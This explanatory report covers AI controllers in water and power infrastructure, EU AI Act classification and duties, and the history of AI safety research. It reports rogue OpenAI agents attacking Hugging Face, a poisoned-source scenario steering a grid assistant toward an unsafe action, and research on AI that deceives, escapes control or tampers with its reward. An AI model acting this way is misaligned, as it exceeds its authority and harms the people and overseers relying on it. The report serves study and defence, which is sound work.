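Approval is the hardest of these to arrange. The controller makes 288 decisions a day, so approving them all at one minute each would take almost five hours. Someone who approves nearly everything will probably stop looking closely, as Uber's operator did in Tempe. An operator could more practically approve a schedule once a day, let the controller make small adjustments, and rely on an alarm if a reading crosses a threshold.

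Whether this is safe depends on how quickly an error can cause harm. Suppose the tower holds 1,000 cubic metres and is 60% full, and the town uses 150 cubic metres an hour. If the controller wrongly stops the pumps, the level takes 80 minutes to fall to 40%, where an alarm sounds. The operator then has another 80 minutes before the level reaches 20%, the reserve for firefighting. But if the level gauge is stuck at 60%, no alarm sounds. The agencies recommend using other sensors to check AI, and here a pressure gauge at the foot of the tower could reveal the fault.

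A valve that closes too quickly can send a pressure wave through a pipe and burst it within seconds. No operator could react in time, so the valve needs a hard limit on how fast it can close.

### What the EU AI Act counts as a safety component

The AI Act puts its main duties on a list of "high-risk" uses. For infrastructure, the list covers AI intended as a safety component in the management and operation of critical digital infrastructure or road traffic, or in the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, clarifies what a safety component is. A component can qualify in either of two ways:

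- By purpose: its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to the health and safety of people or to property.
- By failure: its failure or malfunction endangers the health and safety of people or property.

AI used solely for non-safety aspects of performance, efficiency, automation or convenience does not qualify, unless its failure would endanger health and safety.

Two months earlier, the European Commission had published a narrower interpretation in its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026). According to *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026), a summary by the law firm McCann FitzGerald, the draft requires a safety component to directly protect the physical integrity of the infrastructure. The operator must also be a critical entity under the 2022 directive. The same controller could therefore be high-risk at one water company and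 fall outside this category at a smaller one. Operators need not tell suppliers whether they are critical entities, but they can demand compliance when they buy.

The table shows some of the European Commission's draft examples.

| Area | High-risk | Not high-risk |
|---|---|---|
| Digital infrastructure | Controlling fire alarms in a cloud computing centre | Predicting the load on a network |
| Road traffic | Adjusting traffic lights to the traffic | Analysing traffic flow without changing the signals |
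| Water | Monitoring water pressure; predicting sewage overflows that affect drinking water | – |
| Gas | – | Predicting pipeline maintenance, if separate safety systems keep working |
| Heating | – | Patrol robots that can only detect problems |
| Electricity | Detecting anomalies to support decisions on load, stability or shutdown | Forecasting demand or imbalances; warning of possible outages |

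The draft's electricity examples are hard to reconcile. In one, anomaly detection is high-risk if it supports decisions about critical functions, but in another it is exempt if a human operator checks the results. Under the general part of the draft, however, human involvement does not affect whether a system is high-risk.

The Commission exempts outage warnings partly because a false warning does not cause an outage. This reasoning overlooks missed warnings, which were the danger in Ohio in August 2003. The Commission also acknowledges that a bad forecast of imbalances could affect grid stability, but it sees no direct link to harm.

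The final guidelines will have to take account of the July amendments, under which a component can qualify simply because its failure is dangerous. The Commission planned to adopt the guidelines by the end of 2026, according to *Draft high-risk guidelines* (2026), from the newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded.

### Is the water company's controller high-risk?

Under the draft guidelines, the company's controller can fall into this category only if the Netherlands has designated the company as a critical entity. Even then, its classification depends on what the learned component does.

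| Learned component | Probable result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasts tomorrow's water demand | Not high-risk | It resembles the exempt forecasts of electricity demand |
| Sets pumps and valves to save electricity | Depends on the consequences of failure | Optimisation is exempt only if failure would not endanger health and safety |
| Monitors pressure and stops the pumps to prevent a burst | High-risk | Its purpose is to prevent harm |

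The company's controller belongs in the second row. It would probably be high-risk if a failure could endanger health by letting the pressure drop so far that dirty groundwater seeped into the pipes. But if a separate hard limit maintains the pressure whatever the controller commands, the company could argue that a failure would only waste electricity.

This gives companies a reason to build independent protections, which safety engineers already recommend. However, the public's safety then depends on the hard limit. If the limit is ordinary software, the AI Act does not cover it, and other safety rules have to ensure that it works.

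The company cannot avoid the duties just by having a person approve each command or by splitting the controller into a forecaster, an optimiser and a program that sends commands. Under the draft guidelines, authorities assess such parts together if their combined output materially influences a decision. A demand forecaster that is exempt by itself could therefore be covered as part of a controller.

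The Act also lets providers exempt some systems that only perform narrow or preparatory tasks. McCann FitzGerald expects this exemption to help few infrastructure operators, because a system that directly protects equipment does more than that.

### Duties and start dates

The Act divides the duties between the provider, which develops the system or sells it under its own name, and the deployer, which uses it. Here the provider is the supplier, and it must:

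- manage risks throughout the system's life;
- use suitable data for training and testing;
- write technical documentation and design the system to keep logs;
- make effective human oversight possible;
- achieve appropriate accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity;
- monitor the system after selling it and report serious incidents.

The water company, as the deployer, must follow the supplier's instructions, assign competent people to oversee the controller, monitor it and keep its logs. If the company finds a serious risk, it must stop using the controller and inform the supplier and the authorities.

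Providers of listed infrastructure systems check their own compliance. Among the listed uses, only biometric systems, such as face recognition, may need an outside assessor. A developer's own tests can miss serious weaknesses, as happened with the sepsis alarm.

A company that gives an ordinary optimiser a safety task can itself become the provider. The original supplier must then share its documentation, describe known ways the system can fail and allow access for testing. The supplier is exempt if it clearly specified that customers must not turn its product into a high-risk system.

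The duties were due to start on 2 August 2026. The European Parliament's *Text adopted by Parliament, 1st reading/single reading* (2026) records a vote of 423 to 57 for the amendments, with 174 abstentions. The amendments took effect on 27 July, six days before the original deadline, and postponed the duties by 16 months. The new dates affect the controller as follows:

- If its type and model first reach the market or enter service on or after 2 December 2027, the supplier and the company must comply from the start.
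- If they do so earlier, the duties apply only after a significant change to the design.
- If it is an older system intended for public authorities, the supplier and user must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

Under the second rule, a supplier that lawfully sells one controller in November 2027 can keep selling identical ones for years without meeting the new requirements. The meaning of "identical" is less clear for a system that learns. DeepMind and Trane, for example, retrained their building controller every day, and the amended rule does not specify whether retraining counts as a change of design.

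AI built into regulated products can follow a different timetable. For example, a pump sold with a learned safety function may come under the EU's machinery law, which is due to have matching requirements by 2 August 2028.

### Running for weeks without the cloud

In May 2026 CISA launched CI Fortify, an initiative to prepare US infrastructure for a conflict in which attackers target its control systems and communications fail. CISA wants operators to be able to work safely in isolation "for weeks to months" (Cybersecurity Dive) and to practise switching to manual control. ComplexDiscovery's *CISA’s CI Fortify rewrites the disconnection playbook for critical infrastructure* lists cloud platforms among the services operators should expect to be unreliable. In July, CISA (2026) and international partners published further advice on isolating vital systems.

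This advice still allows AI to run in the cloud, but it sets a much higher standard for the fallback. If the water company disconnected its network from the outside, it would immediately lose its AI controller. The old controller would have to run the network for months, instead of the few hours it might otherwise be needed.

The company could keep a copy of the learned controller on site, but the supplier could no longer retrain or repair it. A conflict might also change water use as abruptly as the lockdowns of 2020 changed electricity demand, for example if people left the town or factories closed. The copy would then rely on outdated patterns, and the company might be unable to contact the engineers who understand it.

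Efficiency gains can also reduce the reserves that a fallback needs. Suppose the learned controller predicts demand so well that the company lets the tower's usual level fall from 70% to 50%. If the town uses 150 cubic metres an hour, it has 80 minutes less water in reserve when the old controller takes over. The company could avoid this by raising the level before it disconnects the learned controller, but only if it has some warning.

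### Homeland security, banks and the grid

In November 2024, the US Department of Homeland Security published a framework with separate recommendations for cloud and computing providers, AI developers, infrastructure operators, civil society and the public sector. This division reflects a real difficulty, because neither a water company nor its AI supplier knows both the pipes and the model. Like the joint guidance, the framework is voluntary.

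Bank supervisors have dealt with similar problems for longer. In influential guidance issued in 2011, US regulators asked banks to keep an inventory of their models, monitor how the models performed and have competent people who had not built a model challenge its assumptions. Britain's Prudential Regulation Authority has applied similar principles to large banks since May 2024.

These rules cover forecasts as well as actions, because a wrong estimate can lead to a bad decision. A power company that treated its models this way would review its demand forecaster regularly, even though the Commission's draft does not classify such a forecaster as high-risk. However, validating models one bank at a time may not show that many banks depend on the same supplier, a danger that Danielsson and Uthemann point out.

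The North American Electric Reliability Corporation's mandatory standards require operators to keep the electric grid within its limits, whatever software they use. An operator is therefore responsible if a machine learning forecast leads it to break a limit. That does not ensure that anyone tested the forecast beforehand, and the corporation's papers on AI and machine learning are only advisory.

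### Burdens, gaps and evidence of compliance

EU lawmakers accepted part of the case that the AI Act was too burdensome. In the amendments, they acknowledge that complying had been harder than expected because technical standards were late and national authorities were not ready. They also conclude that the original definition of a safety component was unclear and could have covered more systems than the risks justified.

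The revised rules could still discourage useful tools. One of the Commission's high-risk examples is a system that detects overweight objects on vulnerable bridges. The bridge can operate without it, so a city that finds the duties too expensive might go without this extra protection. An optimiser that only saves money might face no such duties. On the other hand, a city that installs the detector may reduce its inspections, which would put people at risk if the detector failed silently.

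The gaps are also substantial. The EU's rules leave out many forecasts and, under the draft guidelines, operators that no state has designated as critical. Controllers already in use may never have to comply. The joint guidance covers more kinds of system, but nobody has to follow it. It acknowledges that most technical standards for AI were written with office computing in mind, and that it is an open question whether tools for explaining AI decisions are good enough for operational technology.

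There is little evidence yet on whether operators comply. The AI Act's duties for infrastructure have not yet taken effect, and the joint guidance does not require anyone to report on its use. Voluntary advice may still have some effect. Crowell & Moring's *CISA’s CI Fortify initiative signals new expectations for critical infrastructure resilience* (2026), a law firm's note to clients, treats the advice on isolation as an emerging expectation of operators. After a failure, an insurer or court could ask why a water company had ignored the advice.

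## Whether infrastructure drove the field, and where its research went next

Governments now regulate AI in infrastructure because its failures could hurt people. People disagree about whether the same worry led to AI safety research. Some say the field began with engineers and officials who wanted to make systems already in use safe. Others say it began with researchers and funders who worried mainly about future AI far more capable than anything in existence, and who used power grids and cars as examples other scientists would take seriously. Still others credit both motives.

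### The engineers and officials of 2016

The White House workshop in Pittsburgh in June 2016 offers some of the best evidence that existing systems were a motive in their own right. According to one attendee's published notes on both days, most talks dealt with verification and reliability, and cars and health care were common topics. Ed Felten, the deputy US chief technology officer, who had the idea for the event, thought neither "robot apocalypses" nor mass unemployment was likely. Claire Le Goues of Carnegie Mellon University wanted researchers to deal with the problems they already had before talking about Skynet, the hostile AI in the *Terminator* films.

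Some speakers also wanted to protect AI research. Andrew Moore of Carnegie Mellon said that AI could soon save many lives, but that a few accidents could frighten the public and halt AI development. Andrew Grotto of the National Security Council compared AI with genetically modified crops, which public opposition had largely kept out of Europe. This motive does not depend on superintelligence, but it is not specific to infrastructure either, since any widely reported accident could turn the public against AI.

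The notes come from one attendee, who cared most about long-term risks, selected points that bore on them, and warned that this made superintelligence look like a bigger topic than it was. The attendee also talked to only about a dozen people who were not from organisations concerned with existential risk, while 70 to 100 people watched the talks at any one time. However, the attendee was surprised that almost nobody there took long-term concerns seriously, and this observation is more credible because it came from someone who hoped to find support for them.

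Some technical work also began with an infrastructure problem. Julian and colleagues built their collision-avoidance networks to fit older aircraft computers, and verification researchers then adopted the networks as a standard test. Data-centre cooling was one of the problems that led Dalal and colleagues to design their safety layer.

### The worry about far more capable AI

The early funding supports the second account. The Future of Life Institute's 2015 grants gave priority to keeping very advanced AI safe. The Open Philanthropy Project, created by the charity evaluator GiveWell and the foundation Good Ventures, contributed $1,186,000, about a sixth of the total.

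GiveWell's *Future of Life Institute grant* (2015) explains why the funders supported the programme. They thought it plausible that AI would match people at a wide range of cognitive tasks this century, which could lead to deliberate misuse or catastrophic accidents. They also wanted to build a research field, and valued the programme as the first to explicitly seek mainstream academic work on the subject. The main text does not mention power grids, hospitals or cars.

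The research the funders wanted could still be useful for infrastructure. GiveWell lists robustness to unfamiliar situations among the most promising directions and gives Thomas Dietterich's project on anomaly detection as an example. The funders admitted they had little confidence about which directions would prove important for advanced AI.

Dario Amodei helped Open Philanthropy review the first round of applications, about a year before he and his co-authors published *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. At the Pittsburgh workshop, according to the attendee's notes, Amodei described long-term concerns as "extreme versions of accident risk". He thought it was too early to work on them directly and that it was best to start with the safety of current systems. On this view, an agent that mismanages a power grid is a milder case of the same problem, because a badly chosen objective could cause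 both kinds of accident.

At the same event, Eric Horvitz of Microsoft called superintelligence the "elephant in the room" and said it was the reason some people had come. The audience was amused. Horvitz told scientists to engage with the concerns of the public and of worried experts, but did not say whether he considered those concerns reasonable.

Amodei and Chris Olah, who both co-wrote *Concrete Problems*, later helped found the AI company Anthropic. In a conversation among Anthropic's co-founders, one recalled that it seemed to be the first mainstream paper on AI safety. According to a summary of the conversation, the paper was also a political project, meant to build consensus and make safety concerns respectable among researchers. The summary does not quote the speakers, who were looking back years later, so it is weak evidence of what the authors intended in 2016.

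The evidence is clearer for a later agenda. *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021) set out research problems for the whole machine learning community. Two of its four authors, John Schulman and Jacob Steinhardt, had also worked on *Concrete Problems*. In the Alignment Newsletter, which summarises AI safety research, Dan Hendrycks explained that he and his co-authors had avoided the term "AGI" (artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with abilities as broad as a person's). They had also only hinted at existential risks (human extinction or a similarly permanent catastrophe).

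Hendrycks wanted more than a third of machine learning researchers to work on safety, and believed that an agenda only about AGI would never attract that many. He planned to win them over with interesting problems and prestige instead of philosophical arguments. He also argued that researchers who could not be persuaded to work on existing risks would be harder to persuade to work on unfamiliar ones. He therefore saw existing risks as a way to recruit researchers, but also considered them worth reducing.

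### Two motives in one sentence

Dean, Gilbert and colleagues (2021) give the third account in *Axes for Sociotechnical Inquiry in AI Research*. They attribute the field to old concerns about a "technological singularity", a point at which AI improves so fast that people can no longer control it, and to the recent spread of machine learning in critical infrastructure. In their view, both led people to fear that AI research would soon produce systems beyond human control.

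This account is plausible, but it is one sentence in a short historical introduction. That sentence cites a work on the singularity and one by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, but nothing on infrastructure.

Dean and colleagues also place much of the engineering tradition outside AI safety. They distinguish AI safety from research on fairness and from "human-in-the-loop autonomy", the study of robots and other physical systems that work with people. Researchers in the last of these areas adopted mathematical proofs and backup equipment from fields such as aerospace. Dean and colleagues say the three areas have no common origin, and *AI Development for the Public Interest* (Andrus, Dean and colleagues, 2021) traces their histories separately. If this is right, many of the people who knew most about making dangerous machines safe worked outside the field called AI safety.

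### Which account fits the evidence?

The accounts conflict less than they seem to because they describe different people. Concern about more capable AI probably came first for the main funders and for at least some of the people who wrote the agendas. *Concrete Problems* illustrates all five of its problems with a fictional cleaning robot, so it didn't need examples from infrastructure. Only two of the Future of Life Institute's first 37 grants clearly funded research on a critical system, and most of that grant money would probably not have existed without the worry about advanced AI. For many of the engineers and officials in Pittsburgh, however, cars and hospitals were reason enough to work on safety.

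Stated motives are uncertain evidence because people adapt them to their audience. Hendrycks left existential risk in the background for academic readers. Amodei may have stressed current systems in Pittsburgh because he was speaking to sceptics. Applicants to the Future of Life Institute, by contrast, had an incentive to stress very advanced AI.

Infrastructure gave researchers questions with answers they could check, such as whether a neural network ever gives a particular turning advisory. It seems to have done more to shape particular methods than to start the field.

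### *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* and its companion

Hendrycks and colleagues divide the field into four areas:

- Robustness: withstanding rare events and deliberate attacks.
- Monitoring: detecting misuse, errors and unexpected abilities.
- Alignment: giving AI goals that reflect human values, and making it pursue them safely.
- External safety: using machine learning to reduce dangers around AI systems, such as cyberattacks and poor decisions by institutions.

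They argue for starting early, citing an estimate that about 75% of the decisions most critical to a system's safety are made early in its development. They also warn that companies may cut corners to keep up with competitors, and give the example of Boeing's 737 MAX, whose two crashes killed 346 people.

These examples include real disasters, while none of the infrastructure examples in the first agendas was a real failure of a learned component. But the 737 MAX crashes were not machine learning failures either, and the paper's account of the 2010 flash crash is too simple. Hendrycks and colleagues write that automated trading systems overreacted and wiped out a trillion dollars of stock value in minutes, but most of the loss was temporary, and the fastest traders seem to have kept to their usual trading pattern.

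The paper's discussion of stop signs has held up better. A car sometimes has to ignore a stop sign, such as one on a shirt, on the side of a bus or upside down in a traffic officer's hand. Hendrycks and colleagues doubted that more data alone would solve such cases, because each is rare and there are many kinds. Waymo's recalls of 2025 and 2026 involved similar situations, including stopped school buses and junctions where police direct traffic.

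In a companion post, Hendrycks presents work on many of the same problems as a way to reduce existential risk. He explains there that much of the paper's academic audience would not have been receptive to a full discussion of that risk. The table compares the paper's examples with the reasons he gives in the post and the newsletter.

| Problem | Example in the 2021 paper | Link to existential risk |
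|---|---|---|
| Rare events | The flash crash; unusual stop signs | A powerful AI could start pursuing the wrong goal in an unfamiliar situation |
| Deliberate attacks | Malware that evades a detector | One AI could exploit errors in another that is supposed to represent human values |
| Anomaly detection | Warning the operators of hazardous systems | People could detect an AI that deceives them or escapes their control |
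| Cybersecurity | Attacks on power grids | Thieves could steal and spread dangerous models |

A researcher's motive makes little difference to the work on these problems, since a better anomaly detector would help a grid operator whatever risk its inventor had in mind. Motive matters more in choosing which problems to work on. The companion post gives its highest importance rating to making AI averse to gaining power. That would do little for a pump controller or a demand forecaster, so a researcher concerned only with infrastructure would probably work on something else.

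### The turn to language models

Meanwhile, AI safety researchers were turning to language models. In 2017 one of Amodei's teams at OpenAI trained a simulated figure to do backflips by asking people which attempts looked better. Amodei then wanted to apply human feedback to language models, because people could discuss values and preferences with them. GPT-3, a much larger model that OpenAI released in 2020, changed the field's direction. Hendrycks wrote in the newsletter that he needed about a year to reorient himself after GPT-3, and that the 2021 agenda would have been far more confused if he had written it a year earlier.

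Language models raised problems that demand-forecasting models do not. GPT-3 learned some arithmetic although nobody had specifically trained it to, so developers could no longer assume they knew what a model could do. Language models also gave fluent but false explanations. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore proposed research on honesty and on scanning models for hidden abilities, alongside older problems such as rare events.

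Language models probably also reduced the need for examples from infrastructure. In 2016, researchers who wanted to discuss a capable agent with a bad objective had to imagine one in charge of a power grid. Once general-purpose models existed, researchers could experiment on them directly.

The change also made "safety" harder to define. *Science of Safe AI* (2025) reports on a February 2025 workshop at the University of Pennsylvania for researchers in a US National Science Foundation programme on safe learning systems. Autonomous robots and control systems had prompted the programme. Engineers can often state a safety requirement for a robot arm in physical terms, such as a minimum distance from people. According to the workshop report, safety is just as important for a chatbot or a system that recommends medical treatment, but is less well defined and depends more on context. The participants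 proposed a wider research agenda that includes such systems.

### What 383 papers were about

In *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) challenge the idea that AI safety is mainly about existential risk. They argue that this idea puts off researchers with other motives, misleads the public, and turns people who doubt such risks against safety measures in general. To find out what the field studies, they reviewed its literature, most of which was peer-reviewed.

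They searched two databases of academic publications, Web of Science and Scopus, until 1 November 2023. A paper had to contain a term for AI or machine learning, a word beginning with "safe", "robust" or "align", and a term for some stage of a system's life, such as "design" or "deploy". The search found 2,666 papers, and following references to and from 11 influential papers added another 117. After reading abstracts and then full texts, they kept 383, or about one in seven.

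They sorted the risks in these papers into eight types, here from most to least common:

1. Noise and outliers in data
2. Lack of monitoring
3. Misspecified systems, such as wrong requirements
4. Lack of control enforcement, including goals that conflict with human preferences
5. Unsafe exploration
6. Deliberate attacks on models
7. Data that change over time
8. Undesirable behaviour, such as an AI tampering with its own reward

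The few papers that directly discuss existential risk are in the last and smallest group. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh conclude that AI safety is a natural extension of older work on the safety of technology, though they do not want to play down existential risk.

The reviewers' method favours this conclusion. Searching for "robust" brings in many papers on classifiers that tolerate bad data, whose authors may never have considered themselves part of AI safety. The reviewers removed papers that showed no clear need for safe AI, but they also left out most papers without peer review and online forums, where much of the work on existential risk appears. They acknowledge that forums are central to some parts of the field.

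The review also excluded papers that were too specific to one application. It might have excluded Venzke and colleagues' proofs about power-flow networks for this reason, although they are plainly safety research. The counts therefore probably understate work on infrastructure too.

A paper's topic does not show why its author chose it. A search would classify Hendrycks's work on rare events as ordinary robustness research, although he did it partly to reduce existential risk. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh provide good evidence that much published research applies to current systems, but weaker evidence about what motivated it. The field's resemblance to older engineering also does not show that it grew out of that engineering.

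### The safety engineers' agenda of 2025

The National Academies found in 2025 that machine learning researchers and safety engineers still had different methods, standards and cultures. Their agenda, published that October, calls for a new engineering discipline that combines the two fields. These differences suggest that AI safety did not simply grow out of safety engineering.

The agenda covers physical systems such as cars, medical robots and the power grid. It defines safety as protecting people, property and the environment from physical harm, and explicitly excludes the broader concerns called "AI safety". Chatbots are outside its scope, and so is the flash crash, which caused financial damage but no physical harm.

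The agenda is still closely linked to the earlier research. The National Academies state in the front matter that Open Philanthropy paid for the study and that Dietterich, who spoke in Pittsburgh in 2016, sat on the committee. Open Philanthropy had entered the field because of human-level AI, but the agenda it paid for was about cars and power grids.

The committee illustrates the gap by comparing one of the best image classifiers, which was right 97% of the time on a standard test, with a common target for safety-critical systems, an error rate of one in a billion. The classifier's error rate is 30 million times higher than the target. The comparison is rough because the test counts every wrong label, including mistakes that wouldn't stop a car from braking, such as confusing two breeds of dog, whereas safety targets usually count dangerous failures over a period of use.

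Engineers can reduce the gap by combining imperfect components. If a car's detectors each miss 3% of obstacles, and their errors are independent, it takes six detectors to bring the chance that they all miss the same obstacle below one in a billion (0.03⁶ ≈ 7 × 10⁻¹⁰). As with redundant programs, the real chance could be much higher, because fog can affect several detectors at once.

The committee therefore also wants learned components to recognise when they are likely to be wrong. It asks for research on four abilities:

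- Estimating the uncertainty of each individual output, so that the system can take precautions when it is high.
- Tracing an error back to the training data, or to conditions outside those the component was built for.
- Noticing unfamiliar inputs, such as an X-ray that shows a new disease.
- Staying accurate under a known range of disturbances.

Amodei's group and Dietterich had already asked for most of this in 2016. The committee adds engineering detail. It treats the training examples as a learned component's specification, and wants tools for stating what they must contain, such as how much variation in weather or lighting. It also wants an "outer loop", in which people or software detect new situations during use, collect data on them and retrain the component. The loop still depends on detecting new situations, and the committee acknowledges that nobody can fully check this ability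 before deployment.

### AI as a threat to infrastructure

The committee also left out deliberate attacks, which have since become a larger part of the debate. Hendrycks and colleagues had already warned in 2021 that machine learning could make cyberattacks cheaper and more common, and listed power grids as a possible target. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Is Assisting Cyberattacks* argues that an AI able to attack critical infrastructure from start to finish without human help could do harm comparable to that of nuclear weapons, and might be easier to obtain.

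An attack of this kind does not have to begin with a human attacker. The same newsletter discusses an incident in which rogue OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The incident shows that agents outside their developer's control can attack real systems, although the target was not critical infrastructure such as a power grid.

*Could AI Enable Catastrophic Cyberattacks on the US Power Grid?*, by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, examines one extreme case, an attack that causes $100 billion of damage. GovAI estimates that this would take a blackout affecting around 100 million people for roughly a week. The disruption would be some 10,000 times greater than in any recorded cyberattack on a grid.

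The study found that the main limit on attackers is the difficulty of coordinating many different skills against many targets, rather than a single technical obstacle that AI would have to remove. GovAI therefore considers the $100 billion scenario a poor trigger for costly precautions designed for it alone. An AI that let less skilled attackers do this much damage would probably pose even more serious risks elsewhere. The most powerful states may already be able to carry out such an attack, but fear of retaliation deters them outside wartime. Attacks causing $10 billion of damage seem considerably easier, so GovAI suggests that $10 billion may be a more useful warning level.

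The conclusion depends on coordination remaining difficult. That limit could weaken quickly, because large teams of AI agents might be especially good at coordinating many tasks. There is no real case against which to test the estimate. *US grid grows more vulnerable to cyberattacks* (McDonnell, 2026) reported that, as of March 2026, the US had avoided a large-scale breach of its grid, although a senior energy official said the threat was growing.

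*SoK*, a survey from August 2026, shows where the research is thin. In it, Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues at CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, reviewed 226 sources on general-purpose AI and the security of critical infrastructure. They sorted the sources by five questions, and one source could count under several.

| Question | Sources |
|---|---|
| What new abilities does AI give attackers and defenders? | 157 |
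| How can attackers compromise AI through its data, models or suppliers? | 65 |
| Do people keep effective control? | 40 |
| Can organisations detect failures, respond and recover? | 35 |
| How do failures spread between systems? | 23 |

Only about a tenth of the sources deal with how failures spread between systems, although such a spread turned local faults into a regional blackout in 2003. Thapa and colleagues explain that these cascading failures are hard to observe and test when AI is involved. They found the strongest evidence for attacks in which AI assists people or works partly by itself, and less evidence for attacks on infrastructure that AI carries out entirely by itself. Their search ended in January 2026, so it does not cover the more capable models released since then.

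One of their scenarios combines AI that attacks infrastructure with AI that helps run it. A grid operator uses an AI assistant to look up manuals and procedures. An attacker tampers with one of the assistant's sources, and the assistant recommends an unsafe action that looks routine. A hurried operator accepts it, which could strain neighbouring systems.

Thapa and colleagues recommend limiting what an AI system may do and connect to, requiring human approval for some actions, and keeping a way to undo them. These measures resemble the hard limits and fallbacks engineers already use against accidents. Security researchers often assume that experts can inspect a model and test it offline, but a utility may have to protect a supplier's closed model running on old equipment that it cannot switch off.

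Defenders can use AI too, but attackers can try a new tool immediately, while a utility must first check that it won't disrupt service. A US executive order of 2 June 2026 was meant to reduce this disadvantage. According to S&P Global, it set up a central channel for infrastructure operators, the government and leading AI companies to fix vulnerabilities together before attackers exploit them. It also directed federal agencies to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities obtain AI tools for defence.
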